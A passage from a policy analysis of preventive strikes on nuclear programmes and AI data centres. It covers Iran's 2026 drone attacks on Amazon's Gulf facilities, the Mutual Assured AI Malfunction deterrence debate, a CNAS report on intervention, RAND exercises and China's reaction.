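By contrast, they find no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. They conclude that states will accept significant consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

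The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, where a positive number means that an attack is more likely. The 95% range is about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very unlikely to be zero, but with so few cases it could be moderate or very large. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a record of attempts to check the study, lists another team that got the same result from the original data and code. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show that the researchers classified each case correctly.

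The data cover attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so they are of little help in predicting how the United States and China would treat each other's data centres. They also do not distinguish between programmes that a government attacked and those it only seriously considered attacking. The findings may therefore better explain why Kennedy's officials drew up plans against China than why President Johnson did not carry them out.

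### Deadlines, hostility and retaliation

Two more cases help separate the possible explanations. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where North Korea was removing fuel that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. American officials feared that North Korea would respond by shelling Seoul and starting a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and they negotiated a freeze instead. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had almost finished building. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for Syria's president to ignore it, and he did not retaliate.

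| Programme | Deadline | Retaliation the attacker could expect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, to 1954 | First Soviet bomb, then a large arsenal | War in Europe, and later nuclear attack | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | First test | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Fuelling of the reactor | Little, because Iraq was fighting Iran | Attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Removal of fuel from the reactor | Shelling of Seoul and a major war | No attack |
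| Syria, 2007 | Start of the reactor | Little, if Israel kept the raid quiet | Attack |
| Iran, 2012 | Move to Fordow | Missiles, and rockets from Hezbollah | No attack |
| Iran, 2025 | Recovery of Iran's defences | Missiles, but much less from its allies | Attack |

Expected retaliation is a much better guide to which programmes were struck than deadlines or hostility. States struck when they expected to suffer little and held back when they feared a wider war. Every potential attacker had a deadline, but four let it pass, and all seven programmes were seen as belonging to dangerous enemies.

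Iran is the most useful comparison because Israel and Iran were in the same nuclear dispute in 2012 and 2025. Israel did not attack in 2012, when Iran's allies were strong and Israeli leaders said the window was closing. It attacked in 2025, when those allies were weak and the Fordow enrichment plant had long been finished. Other things had also changed, including the size of Iran's uranium stockpile and the attitude of the American president. But if a closing window had been the main cause, Israel should have attacked in 2012.

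This pattern seems to conflict with the finding that retaliation does not deter attackers. That may be because broad measures of a country's strength miss what the attacker cares about. Iran's population, economy and army had not changed drastically by 2025, but its ability to bombard Israel through Hezbollah had collapsed. The seven well-known cases may also fit the pattern by chance, in which case it would disappear in a larger set. And some of the evidence about what leaders expected comes from their own later accounts, which can make caution look wiser and boldness less risky than they did at the time.

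Deadlines still affected when attacks happened. Israel would have had little reason to bomb Osirak in June 1981 if Iraq had planned to fuel it in 1985. This agrees with the strike-or-wait example, in which a closing window brings an attack forward only if the attacker is already willing to accept the consequences.

By this reasoning, the data centres most exposed to attack may be those that American companies run in smaller countries, because an attacker can doubt that the United States would go to war over buildings on another country's territory.

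## The strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026

In the first days of Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three buildings in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to a Reuters report cited in Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, this was the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company. The strikes are good evidence of how a group of linked data centres copes with an attack, but weak evidence on whether a closing window of vulnerability prompts one, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun.

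### The attacks and the damage

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states, including those that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, something hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire. In a status post quoted by 404 Media, Amazon at first blamed unspecified "objects". It said the fire department had shut off power and generators while fighting the fire.

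About a day and a half later, Amazon confirmed that drones were the cause. By then it had also lost a second UAE site and one in Bahrain. According to Amazon's status posts, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE and another landed close to the one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

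Accounts differ on the date of the Bahrain attack and the number of direct hits in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* dates the attacks in both countries to the early hours of 1 March, but Amazon first reported trouble in Bahrain on the morning of 2 March. An internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider describes only one direct hit in the UAE. According to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, which summarises the document, a second site had an indirect hit and a small fire.

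The document lists 14 racks (cabinets of servers) at the worst-hit site as out of service and five more as affected. A large data centre has hundreds or thousands of racks, so if the count is complete, lost power and cooling probably caused much more of the disruption than destroyed computers did.

The outage disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operation again in late March, and another attack in early April took it completely offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but the claim remains unconfirmed.

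### Iran's reasons

At first it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, later claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. *A chip deadline and a war* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) quotes the Guard Corps' claim that one Bahrain site had "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". These claims came after the strikes and do not prove that Iran chose the buildings in advance, but the repeated attacks on Bahrain make an accident less likely.

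The strikes had a link to AI, but apparently not to AI training. The American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* treats the attack as a sign of how important AI had become to the American war effort. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, and it is not publicly known whether Claude ran in the damaged buildings. Even if it did, Iran would have been attacking a tool its enemy was already using, which is an ordinary aim in war.

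None of Iran's reported reasons for the strikes involved a training run or a fear that the data centres would soon be harder to hit, and Amazon is not known to have been strengthening them. Iran also had far less to lose than a government at peace, because American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing it. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to destroy a rival's data centres, but they suggest that a war over something else could lead to attacks on data centres within days.

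Iran has since threatened many more companies. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 potential targets, including American technology giants and G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. In April, according to TechSpot, Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. An attacker worried about future AI capacity would have had more reason to hit Stargate than the servers of banks and delivery companies, but Iran is not known to have attacked it.

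EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports a broader threat from October. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told Gulf governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help attack Iran. This threat is closer to the theory of Debs and Monteiro, in which a state threatens force to discourage a rival from building. But Ghalibaf objected to military use of the technology and did not mention a future shift in power.

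### How a cloud region spreads its work

Amazon divides its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones. *BtrLog* (2026), a paper on database storage, defines a zone as one or more data centres isolated from failures such as power cuts, network faults and floods. The zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, according to the Associated Press report *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (WTOP, 2026). The short distances let them exchange data quickly.

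If one zone fails, the others can take over its work, provided they have room. In a region with three equal zones, each can normally be no more than two-thirds full if any two are to carry the whole load. For the region to survive the loss of two zones, each could be no more than one-third full, which would be very expensive.

Some data also exists in only one zone. Amazon's main storage service keeps copies in several zones, but each virtual disk attached to an Amazon server is stored in just one. Copying data between zones costs money and adds delay, so customers have some reason not to do it.

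On 1 March the system at first worked much as Amazon intended. After one UAE zone went down, the company reported the same day that most services had shifted to the other two and were recovering (post copied by the outage tracker IsDown, 2026). Then a second zone failed. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the failed zones. Amazon had to update the software of its main storage service to work with what was left.

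Bahrain went through the same two stages more slowly. After the first strike, servers in the undamaged zones kept running, but when a second zone failed in April, the whole region went offline. Amazon said in September that the damage was more than its multi-zone design could withstand.

Three zones give much less protection against a war than against accidents, because a war can hit them all at once. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two of the three is about 0.03%. Suppose instead that the only danger is a war, with a 2% chance each year, that would give each zone a 50% chance of being knocked out. Each zone's chance of failing is still 1%, but the chance of losing at least two is also 1%, more than thirty times as high as before. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. *Sovereign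 2.0* (2026), a paper on cloud systems in a crisis, notes that designers often plan for a single zone failing but not for a regional conflict.

Iran would not have needed many more drones to attack a few extra sites either. By May the UAE had shot down more than 2,200 Iranian drones, so Iran had enough to send some at every zone. A half-built network of MX shelters would have had the same weakness.

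### Who recovered, and how long it took

Customers that could move their systems to another part of the world did much better. The ride-hailing company Careem moved its systems overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. The software company Kong restored part of its Middle East service from another region by the evening of 2 March, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

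Amazon's own sites took far longer, and its forecasts became steadily worse.

| Date | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Restoring the Bahrain zone would take at least a day |
| 3 March | Recovery in both countries would be "prolonged" |
| 30 April | Recovery would take several months |
| 15 September | It could not restore some data, and had no date for full recovery |

In September Amazon gave up trying to recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

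Other measures of the recovery are harder to interpret. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April. But after Amazon's update of 30 April, MongoDB, a database company that uses Amazon's servers, described Bahrain as not operational in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations*. *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, from ABNA, a news agency sympathetic to Iran, cites a Wall Street Journal count that only five of more than 130 services had recovered in the UAE, and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. That count may make the UAE outage look worse than it was, because Amazon had said in the spring that some customers' systems there still worked normally.

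The war probably caused much of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* points out that repairs were risky while fighting could resume, and that a chip shortage could make replacement parts hard to find. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to import. A single raid on a country otherwise at peace might cause a much shorter outage.

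An AI developer with a checkpoint in another country would probably find it harder to resume work than a bank with backups did. A bank can rent a few servers in Europe, but a developer that lost tens of thousands of chips might not find another available cluster of that size.

### Protection since the strikes

Most of the protective measures reported by late October were still plans. The table lists the main ones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* is the source for the underground option.

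| Measure | Who | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moving customers to other regions | Amazon | Mostly done |
| Replacing damaged equipment | Amazon, in the UAE | Under way |
| Hardening AI sites | G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company | Announced without details |
| Spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country | UAE | Under consideration |
| Underground data centres and drone defences | UAE | Under consideration |
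| Backup servers in embassies abroad | Gulf governments | Under discussion |

The largest change would be to the UAE's campus plan. The country had intended to put all 5 gigawatts on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi, but is considering a nationwide network of data centres instead. The strikes on Amazon's data centres suggest that each new site would need to be able to work without the others.

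Data embassies would give a backup location to states that run their own servers and may otherwise have nowhere to move their work. Large cloud companies mostly don't have this problem, since a company like Amazon can move a customer's work to another continent. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without permission. Gulf states would have to persuade a host country to accept the same terms, and none has done so yet.

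Security consultants told Forbes that protecting a data centre site with fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers costs $5 million to $20 million, but these keep out intruders and don't stop missiles. Jammers and nets can stop some drones. Interceptor systems and underground construction cost far more, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that such spending makes building in the Gulf much less attractive economically. He opposed American AI data centres in the region before the war. Operators can also keep spare parts nearby to speed up repairs, though this doesn't make a hit less likely.

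Insurance has become much more expensive. Rallies' *Amazon Outlines $200B 2026 Capex Plan as AWS Absorbs $150M Drone-Strike Loss*, from an investor news feed, gives an unconfirmed figure of $150 million for Amazon's repair costs and customer credits, and says Amazon's insurance excluded acts of war.

The attacks do not seem to have led to a common standard for protecting data centres. June Park, a political economist, says that cloud companies are debating whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to American chips. In July, however, the United States made it easier for G42 and several American companies to bring advanced chips into the UAE.

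Construction has largely continued. EnterpriseAM found no broad stoppage at the Gulf's major AI sites, although ABNA claims that OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi has been suspended completely. G42's data centre division expects to deliver the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE by the end of 2026. But supply problems have caused delays, and some developers' boards have become more cautious about new projects.

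The possible redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus is not expected to change Stargate's first gigawatt, which is already under construction, so its chips will probably be running on one site before the UAE has built the rest of a dispersed network. Iran's threats have continued. EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece's largest solar projects* cites a Reuters report that Iran has drawn up plans to cut undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel resume their attacks. Damage to enough cables could cut data centres off from customers abroad even if the buildings were well protected.

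## Proposals and exercises on striking a rival's AI project

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres during a war, but does not seem to have been trying to stop anyone from building a better AI model. No government has admitted attacking a rival's AI project for that reason. Any estimate of whether one would has to rely on theory, older cases such as those involving nuclear programmes, and exercises in which experts act out an imaginary crisis.

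Strategists disagree widely about how likely a state is to sabotage a rival's AI project. Some think sabotage is so likely that fear of it could deter both sides from racing. Others doubt that a nuclear-armed state would recognise the danger in time, or dare to act if it did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known forecast is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

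Unlike mutual assured destruction (MAD), which deters states from using a weapon, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to deter them from developing one. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get far ahead in AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would feel threatened however the project turned out. A superintelligent system might kill people everywhere if the developer lost control of it, and the developer could dominate everyone else if it kept control. A promise to use the system kindly would not fully reassure a rival, because the developer could still lose control by accident.

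They describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses:

1. Spying on the project
2. Covert sabotage by hackers or insiders
3. Open cyberattacks that visibly disrupt the work
4. Physical attacks on data centres
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical attacks on a rival's AI project would probably be unnecessary. It proposes that rivals discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. It also proposes building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

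In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney say MAIM depends on three beliefs: that the first country to reach superintelligence will be able to dominate the world, that China would rather risk a war than let the United States dominate it, and that the United States would rather slow down than fight China. If all three are true, the threat of sabotage should lead both countries to hold back.

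An example with invented numbers illustrates the tension between the last two beliefs. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to the United States, slowing down together is worth 6, and a conflict over sabotage is worth 2. If q is the chance that China carries out its threat, racing is worth 10(1 − q) + 2q, or 10 − 8q, so the United States should slow down only if q is above 50%. If the conflict could turn nuclear and is worth −10 instead, racing is worth 10 − 20q, and the threshold falls to 20%. But China would suffer in a nuclear war too, which makes its threat harder to believe.

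MAIM in effect proposes to keep the window of vulnerability open forever. A rival that can sabotage a project as easily next year as today has no reason to hurry. This is why Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose hardening, and Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout plan would close the window they want to keep open. Even with data centres left exposed, the rival would still face one deadline, because sabotage would come too late once a decisive training run had finished. The rival would have to recognise such a run before it finished, and critics think this is the scheme's weakest point.

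### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI progress has no obvious trigger for retaliation, unlike a nuclear crisis. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, China has to decide which step warrants a response, and each may look too minor to fight over. Some of their objections build on an earlier commentary by the strategists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Mueller later co-wrote the Rideout plan.

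How serious this problem is depends on what an attack achieves. Suppose the leader plans ten steps that would each harm the rival by 5 units, and attacking would harm the rival by 20. If an attack only cancels the next step, it is never worth making, and the leader can take all ten. If it stops the whole process, it prevents a loss of 50 and is worth making at the start. Small steps therefore protect the leader mainly if the rival is unsure where they lead or can cause only brief delays.

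One of the MAIM paper's authors replied in the comments under the article, suggesting a red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. The MAIM paper calls this an "intelligence recursion" because each generation of AI would help build the next. The author expected the recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Governments could also adjust their red lines over time and explain them to each other through official talks or unofficial ones between experts.

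Full automation of AI research is a better threshold than AGI, which people define in many ways, but companies may not reach it all at once. They could automate half of their research, then three-quarters, then nearly all of it, while keeping a few people in charge on paper. To judge how far a company had got, a rival would need to know how it organises its work as well as how many chips it has.

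Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the lead would be large enough to justify a war. When they wrote, they thought China was only about six months behind and could probably steal an American model. They expect a nuclear power could protect its weapons well enough to retaliate against a country with superior AI. IAPS similarly notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. That would depend on how far apart the two countries' capabilities are.

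Another commenter, defending the MAIM paper, accepted this but argued that a short lead could become a large one if AI began to speed up AI research. If research moved ten times faster, for example, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A rival that was comfortable with a six-month gap in January might then find the same gap intolerable by the summer.

### What the rival would know

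Large data centres are easy to see, but Wildeford and Delaney worry that future projects may use hidden sites or spread their training over many places. Even if a project is visible, outsiders may be unable to tell how dangerous its models are. A leader would need great confidence that a rival's models were dangerous before attacking another nuclear power, particularly since governments now regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

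A rival without reliable intelligence could attack the wrong project rather than do nothing. Suppose that 5% of the large training runs it watches are dangerous, and that its analysts raise the alarm for 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, they would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous runs and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, would be real. In the earlier strike-or-wait example, a 30% chance that a project was decisive was enough to justify an immediate strike, if the strike had few downsides for the attacker and would soon stop working.

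The commenter who defended the MAIM paper thinks states are fully able to watch and cripple any project that needs a huge concentration of computing power. That is a fair answer for today's largest sites. The commenter also conceded that this might change if training needed less compute, or if governments took over projects and kept them secret. States would then have to work to stay vulnerable, for example by agreeing to concentrate their compute in known places and disclose how they use it.

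Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could instead harden its data centres, promise massive retaliation for any attack on them, and make it difficult for China to tell how far American AI had advanced. They admit this would be risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would leave a decisive American victory possible.

Secrecy may be the most dangerous part of this alternative. It would deny China the information it needed to choose a target and a date, but China would still know that it was missing information. As Debs and Monteiro argued about hidden arms programmes, a state that cannot see what its rival is building may attack on suspicion. Secrecy would also make it harder for the United States to prove that it had stopped or slowed a project, so China might have less to gain from negotiating.

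### The risk of retaliation

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that the other side might deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China disabled an American AI project, even without firing a missile, it would therefore have to consider the possibility of nuclear war. A missile attack on American soil would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence.

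The attack might also fail or achieve little. The owner could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Even extensive strikes on compute might delay the United States or China by only one to five years, and a government could shorten the delay by taking over the surviving chips and giving them to the interrupted project.

A rival that wanted a long delay would have to attack repeatedly if the threat of sabotage did not work by itself. If each attack caused a three-year delay and had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, thirty years of delay would take ten attacks, and the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 65%. MAIM is therefore much more attractive as a threat that a rival never has to carry out than as a policy of repeated sabotage.

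Defenders of the proposal answer critics by saying they expect most sabotage to be limited and covert, and that a government is less likely to go to war over a training run that mysteriously fails than over a burning building. The commenter suggested that even stealing a model's weights could count as a maiming attack, since theft narrows the gap without destroying anything. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a longer reply to critics that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja published in September 2025, argues in part that deterrence may be flawed but so are the alternatives.

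Covert sabotage would also make the window of vulnerability during construction less important. Building a data center under a mountain protects it from missiles, but not from hackers or a dishonest engineer. A rival confident that it could sabotage the finished site would have little reason to bomb it during construction.

The order in which a state closes its weak points could then matter a great deal. If it improved its computer security first, the rival would lose the quieter options while missiles still worked. The rival would then have to choose between bombing and doing nothing, knowing that bunkers would soon rule out bombing. If the state built its bunkers first, the rival would keep options that are less likely to start a war, but the state's most valuable models would be easier to steal.

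### Why the leader might be the one to strike

Most of the debate about MAIM assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is deciding whether to stop it. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, think that an attack is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

One reason may be that whether leaders attack depends on what they believe AGI will do for its owner. A country that has AGI would know much more about whether those beliefs were true than a country without it, which would be guessing, possibly based on a rival company's marketing.

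The leader may also have a way to attack that would bring less harm to itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the trailing country sees a 30% chance that its rival's project is decisive, which would mean a loss of 100. A strike would work 80% of the time, but the expected harm from retaliation would be 40. The trailing country's expected net gain from striking is 0.3 × 100 × 0.8 − 40 = −16, so it does not attack.

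Now suppose the country ahead already has AGI. It would lose only 40 if its rival caught up, but it is 90% sure this will happen if it does nothing. Its better technology gives a strike a 90% chance of success and reduces the expected loss from retaliation to 10. The net gain from striking is 0.9 × 40 × 0.9 − 10 = 22.4, so it attacks, even though it has much less at stake.

This result depends heavily on how much damage retaliation would do. If the trailing country could still do damage worth 40, the leader's net gain would be −7.6 and it would hold back too. A country's surviving nuclear weapons may therefore do more to protect its AI project from a leader with AGI than anything it does to the data centres.

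The nuclear cases lend some support to this ordering. In all seven of the best-known cases, the state deciding whether to attack had nuclear weapons or was widely believed to have them, and the target had none or was at an early stage of building an arsenal. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's nuclear sites when neither had a bomb, but they were already at war. The seven cases cannot show how a state with a new kind of weapon would treat a rival that already had a large nuclear arsenal, as China does.

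If Burdette and Demelash are right, the data centres in most danger may belong to the country that is behind. The training-run window would be the weeks before that country caught up, and the buildout window would be the years in which it was protecting its own compute. Hardening American data centres would not help close either window. It might make an American attack somewhat more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from Chinese retaliation against its compute.

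The leader would also have more alternatives to a strike. It could use its lead to get further ahead, slow the follower with export controls, or offer the follower a share of the benefits in exchange for restraint. It could also try to prove that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. But the follower would have to believe a promise from a country that was growing stronger, and Fearon's model gives it reason to doubt such promises.

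### An American plan to study intervention

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that considers American action against a Chinese AI project. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and does not predict whether or when anyone will build it. He uses what he calls "informed speculation" to work out how the United States and China might behave.

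He divides the competition into four phases, according to which countries have AGI. For each phase, the table adds possible reasons for an attack, based on the work on preventive war.

| Phase | Who might attack | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are pursuing AGI | Either | To slow the other before it protects its compute |
| One is on the cusp of AGI | The country behind | To prevent a monopoly |
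| One has AGI and the other does not | The country ahead | To preserve its monopoly |
| | The country behind | To limit the damage and gain time to catch up |
| Both have AGI | Either | To keep or regain an advantage, though no monopoly is left to protect |

CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI does not arrive at a definite, observable moment. That would weaken the case for a strike at the end of the second phase, since nobody would know when it was ending. It could also lead a nervous government to treat the first phase as if it were the second.

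Two of the report's other findings are reasons not to rush into a strike. A country with AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which might prove unworkable or too expensive. That leaves rivals time to respond after a training run has finished. The report also describes China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix", in which AGI is a growing priority for the government but less central than it is in Silicon Valley. If this is right, the United States might strike a Chinese data centre to stop AGI and hit a project with a different purpose.

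One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that officials rehearse a crisis to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. He also calls for better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of the most advanced systems, and for putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. At an online event about the report, he said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. This is a sensible place to start, given how badly American analysts misread the Chinese nuclear sites in 1964.

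Press accounts made the report sound more like a call for military strikes. Wilkins (2026) wrote about Stokes under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes to him the view that AGI is inevitable, which the report expressly avoids saying.

In passages that TechRadar quotes, however, Stokes does consider sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls physical attack the final option and the one with "the most escalation risk". His order of options is close to the ladder in the MAIM paper, and both reflect a hope that the milder steps will be enough.

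His phrase "the leading state" could describe either country. If the United States gets AGI first, China could use the same reasoning, and cite an American think tank's analysis, to justify sabotaging American systems.

CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft is less dangerous than bombing, and it could still work after a training run has finished, when destroying the data centre would no longer eliminate the model. A government that believed it could steal the model would have much less reason to attack in the last weeks of the run. But the government would have to be confident of getting the model quickly, and the owner would presumably guard the model more closely than anything else.

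### What players do in an exercise

RAND has run exercises about a race to AGI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one, Two Moonshots, in which China has an ambitious national programme to build AGI and an American company asks the US government for help. Participants had to discuss what the government should do.

The participants could not take the deadline as given, and found that they had to judge whether technical claims about what AI would soon be able to do were true. The Chinese programme's timelines implied such claims, and the American company made similar ones openly when it asked for support. Real officials would have to make the same judgement, and the company would have an obvious interest in persuading them that little time was left.

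The participants also debated what was holding American companies back. They often favoured investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI laboratories access to private, sensitive or classified data. They argued about exactly how American security would suffer if China reached AGI before an American company.

These proposals would help the United States go faster. This fits Powell's point that a state falling behind can often compete instead of fighting. They are only weak evidence that officials would race instead of striking, because a company's request for support naturally leads to a discussion of support. A scenario that began with spies reporting that a Chinese training run would finish in three weeks, with no American project close behind, might produce very different advice.

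The exercise Stokes proposes could test the effect of a closing window more directly. Half the teams could face a rival whose data centres will soon be underground, and the other half one whose data centres will stay exposed, with everything else the same. If the first group attacked more often, the closing window would be the likely reason. The organisers could vary the expected retaliation in the same way, to see whether it matters as much as it seems to have mattered in the nuclear cases.

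Even a well-designed exercise would have limits. Players don't risk losing a city, so they may be bolder than real leaders. AI experts may also take the threat of superintelligence more seriously than a president who first hears about it during a crisis. The players would probably be Americans guessing how Chinese leaders would respond, and that response is the main thing the exercise needs to get right.

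### The reaction in China

Chinese commentators responded angrily to the CNAS report. *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an opinion piece in Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party's publishing group, notes that Stokes had worked in the White House and that Kurt Campbell, a founder of the think tank, later coordinated White House policy on the region. It worries that such people could bring extreme ideas into official policy.

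The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported the charge that a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centres was "reckless in the extreme". It objected that the think tank's report used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and so pushed a technological competition towards a shooting war. The article noted that both countries have nuclear weapons, and said that what such an attack would mean "needs no elaboration". It also acknowledged that Stokes himself had warned of severe tensions and military escalation.

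Neither article states government policy, and newspapers have their own reasons to sound outraged, so the articles are poor evidence of how China would retaliate. They do show how an American study of intervention can look from the other side. Within days, the newspapers presented a recommendation to hold an exercise as evidence that people close to the US government wanted to bomb China.

If Chinese officials came to share that impression, they would have a stronger reason to bury or disperse their data centres, and American planners would then have reason to worry that their window for a strike was closing. The United States could set this off without deciding to attack, because Chinese officials would be acting on what they believed, much as Russian leaders in 1914 acted on their belief that Germany was longing for war.

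The reaction is also a bad sign for the version of MAIM in which rivals agree on a ladder of escalation. Such an agreement would require each government to tell the other which kinds of sabotage it might carry out, and which it could suffer without going to war. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, where that conversation could begin. But Global Times treats data centres, chip plants and power grids as civilian infrastructure that nobody may attack, and a Chinese negotiator would find it hard to say in public that some attacks on them were acceptable.

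## The weeks before a decisive training run finishes

Suppose that China and the United States never agree on which kinds of sabotage they would tolerate, and that one learns the other will finish a decisive training run in three weeks. Once the run ends, the owner can copy the weights to a dozen cities, and no raid could destroy every copy. Waiting for better evidence seems pointless to the rival, because the evidence will arrive too late to act on. Israel reasoned in much the same way when it bombed Osirak before Iraq could fuel the reactor.

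Powell's work on sudden shifts in power strengthens the argument. If the balance changes on a single day, the owner cannot compensate its rival in instalments, as it could during a slow buildout.

But training is more gradual than the argument implies. A partly trained model can already be useful, unlike a partly assembled bomb, and this changes what an attack could achieve.

### How a run works

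Developers now train a leading model in two main stages. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes them in the RAND essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge from a large part of the internet. In reinforcement learning, it then learns by trial and error to solve harder and harder problems. For example, many copies of the model might each try to write a program that passes a test, and the training process then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

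The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) in just under two months on 2,048 chips. Reinforcement learning and other refinements took about 0.2% of the total computing time. Some developers have since made this later stage much larger. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". A rival that watched only for the end of pretraining could therefore misjudge when the model would be finished.

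Reinforcement learning also has a less definite end. Engineers usually decide in advance how much data to use in pretraining, but they can continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving and they can find hard enough problems. They can also turn one pretrained model into several finished ones. The end of the run therefore depends partly on when they decide to stop.

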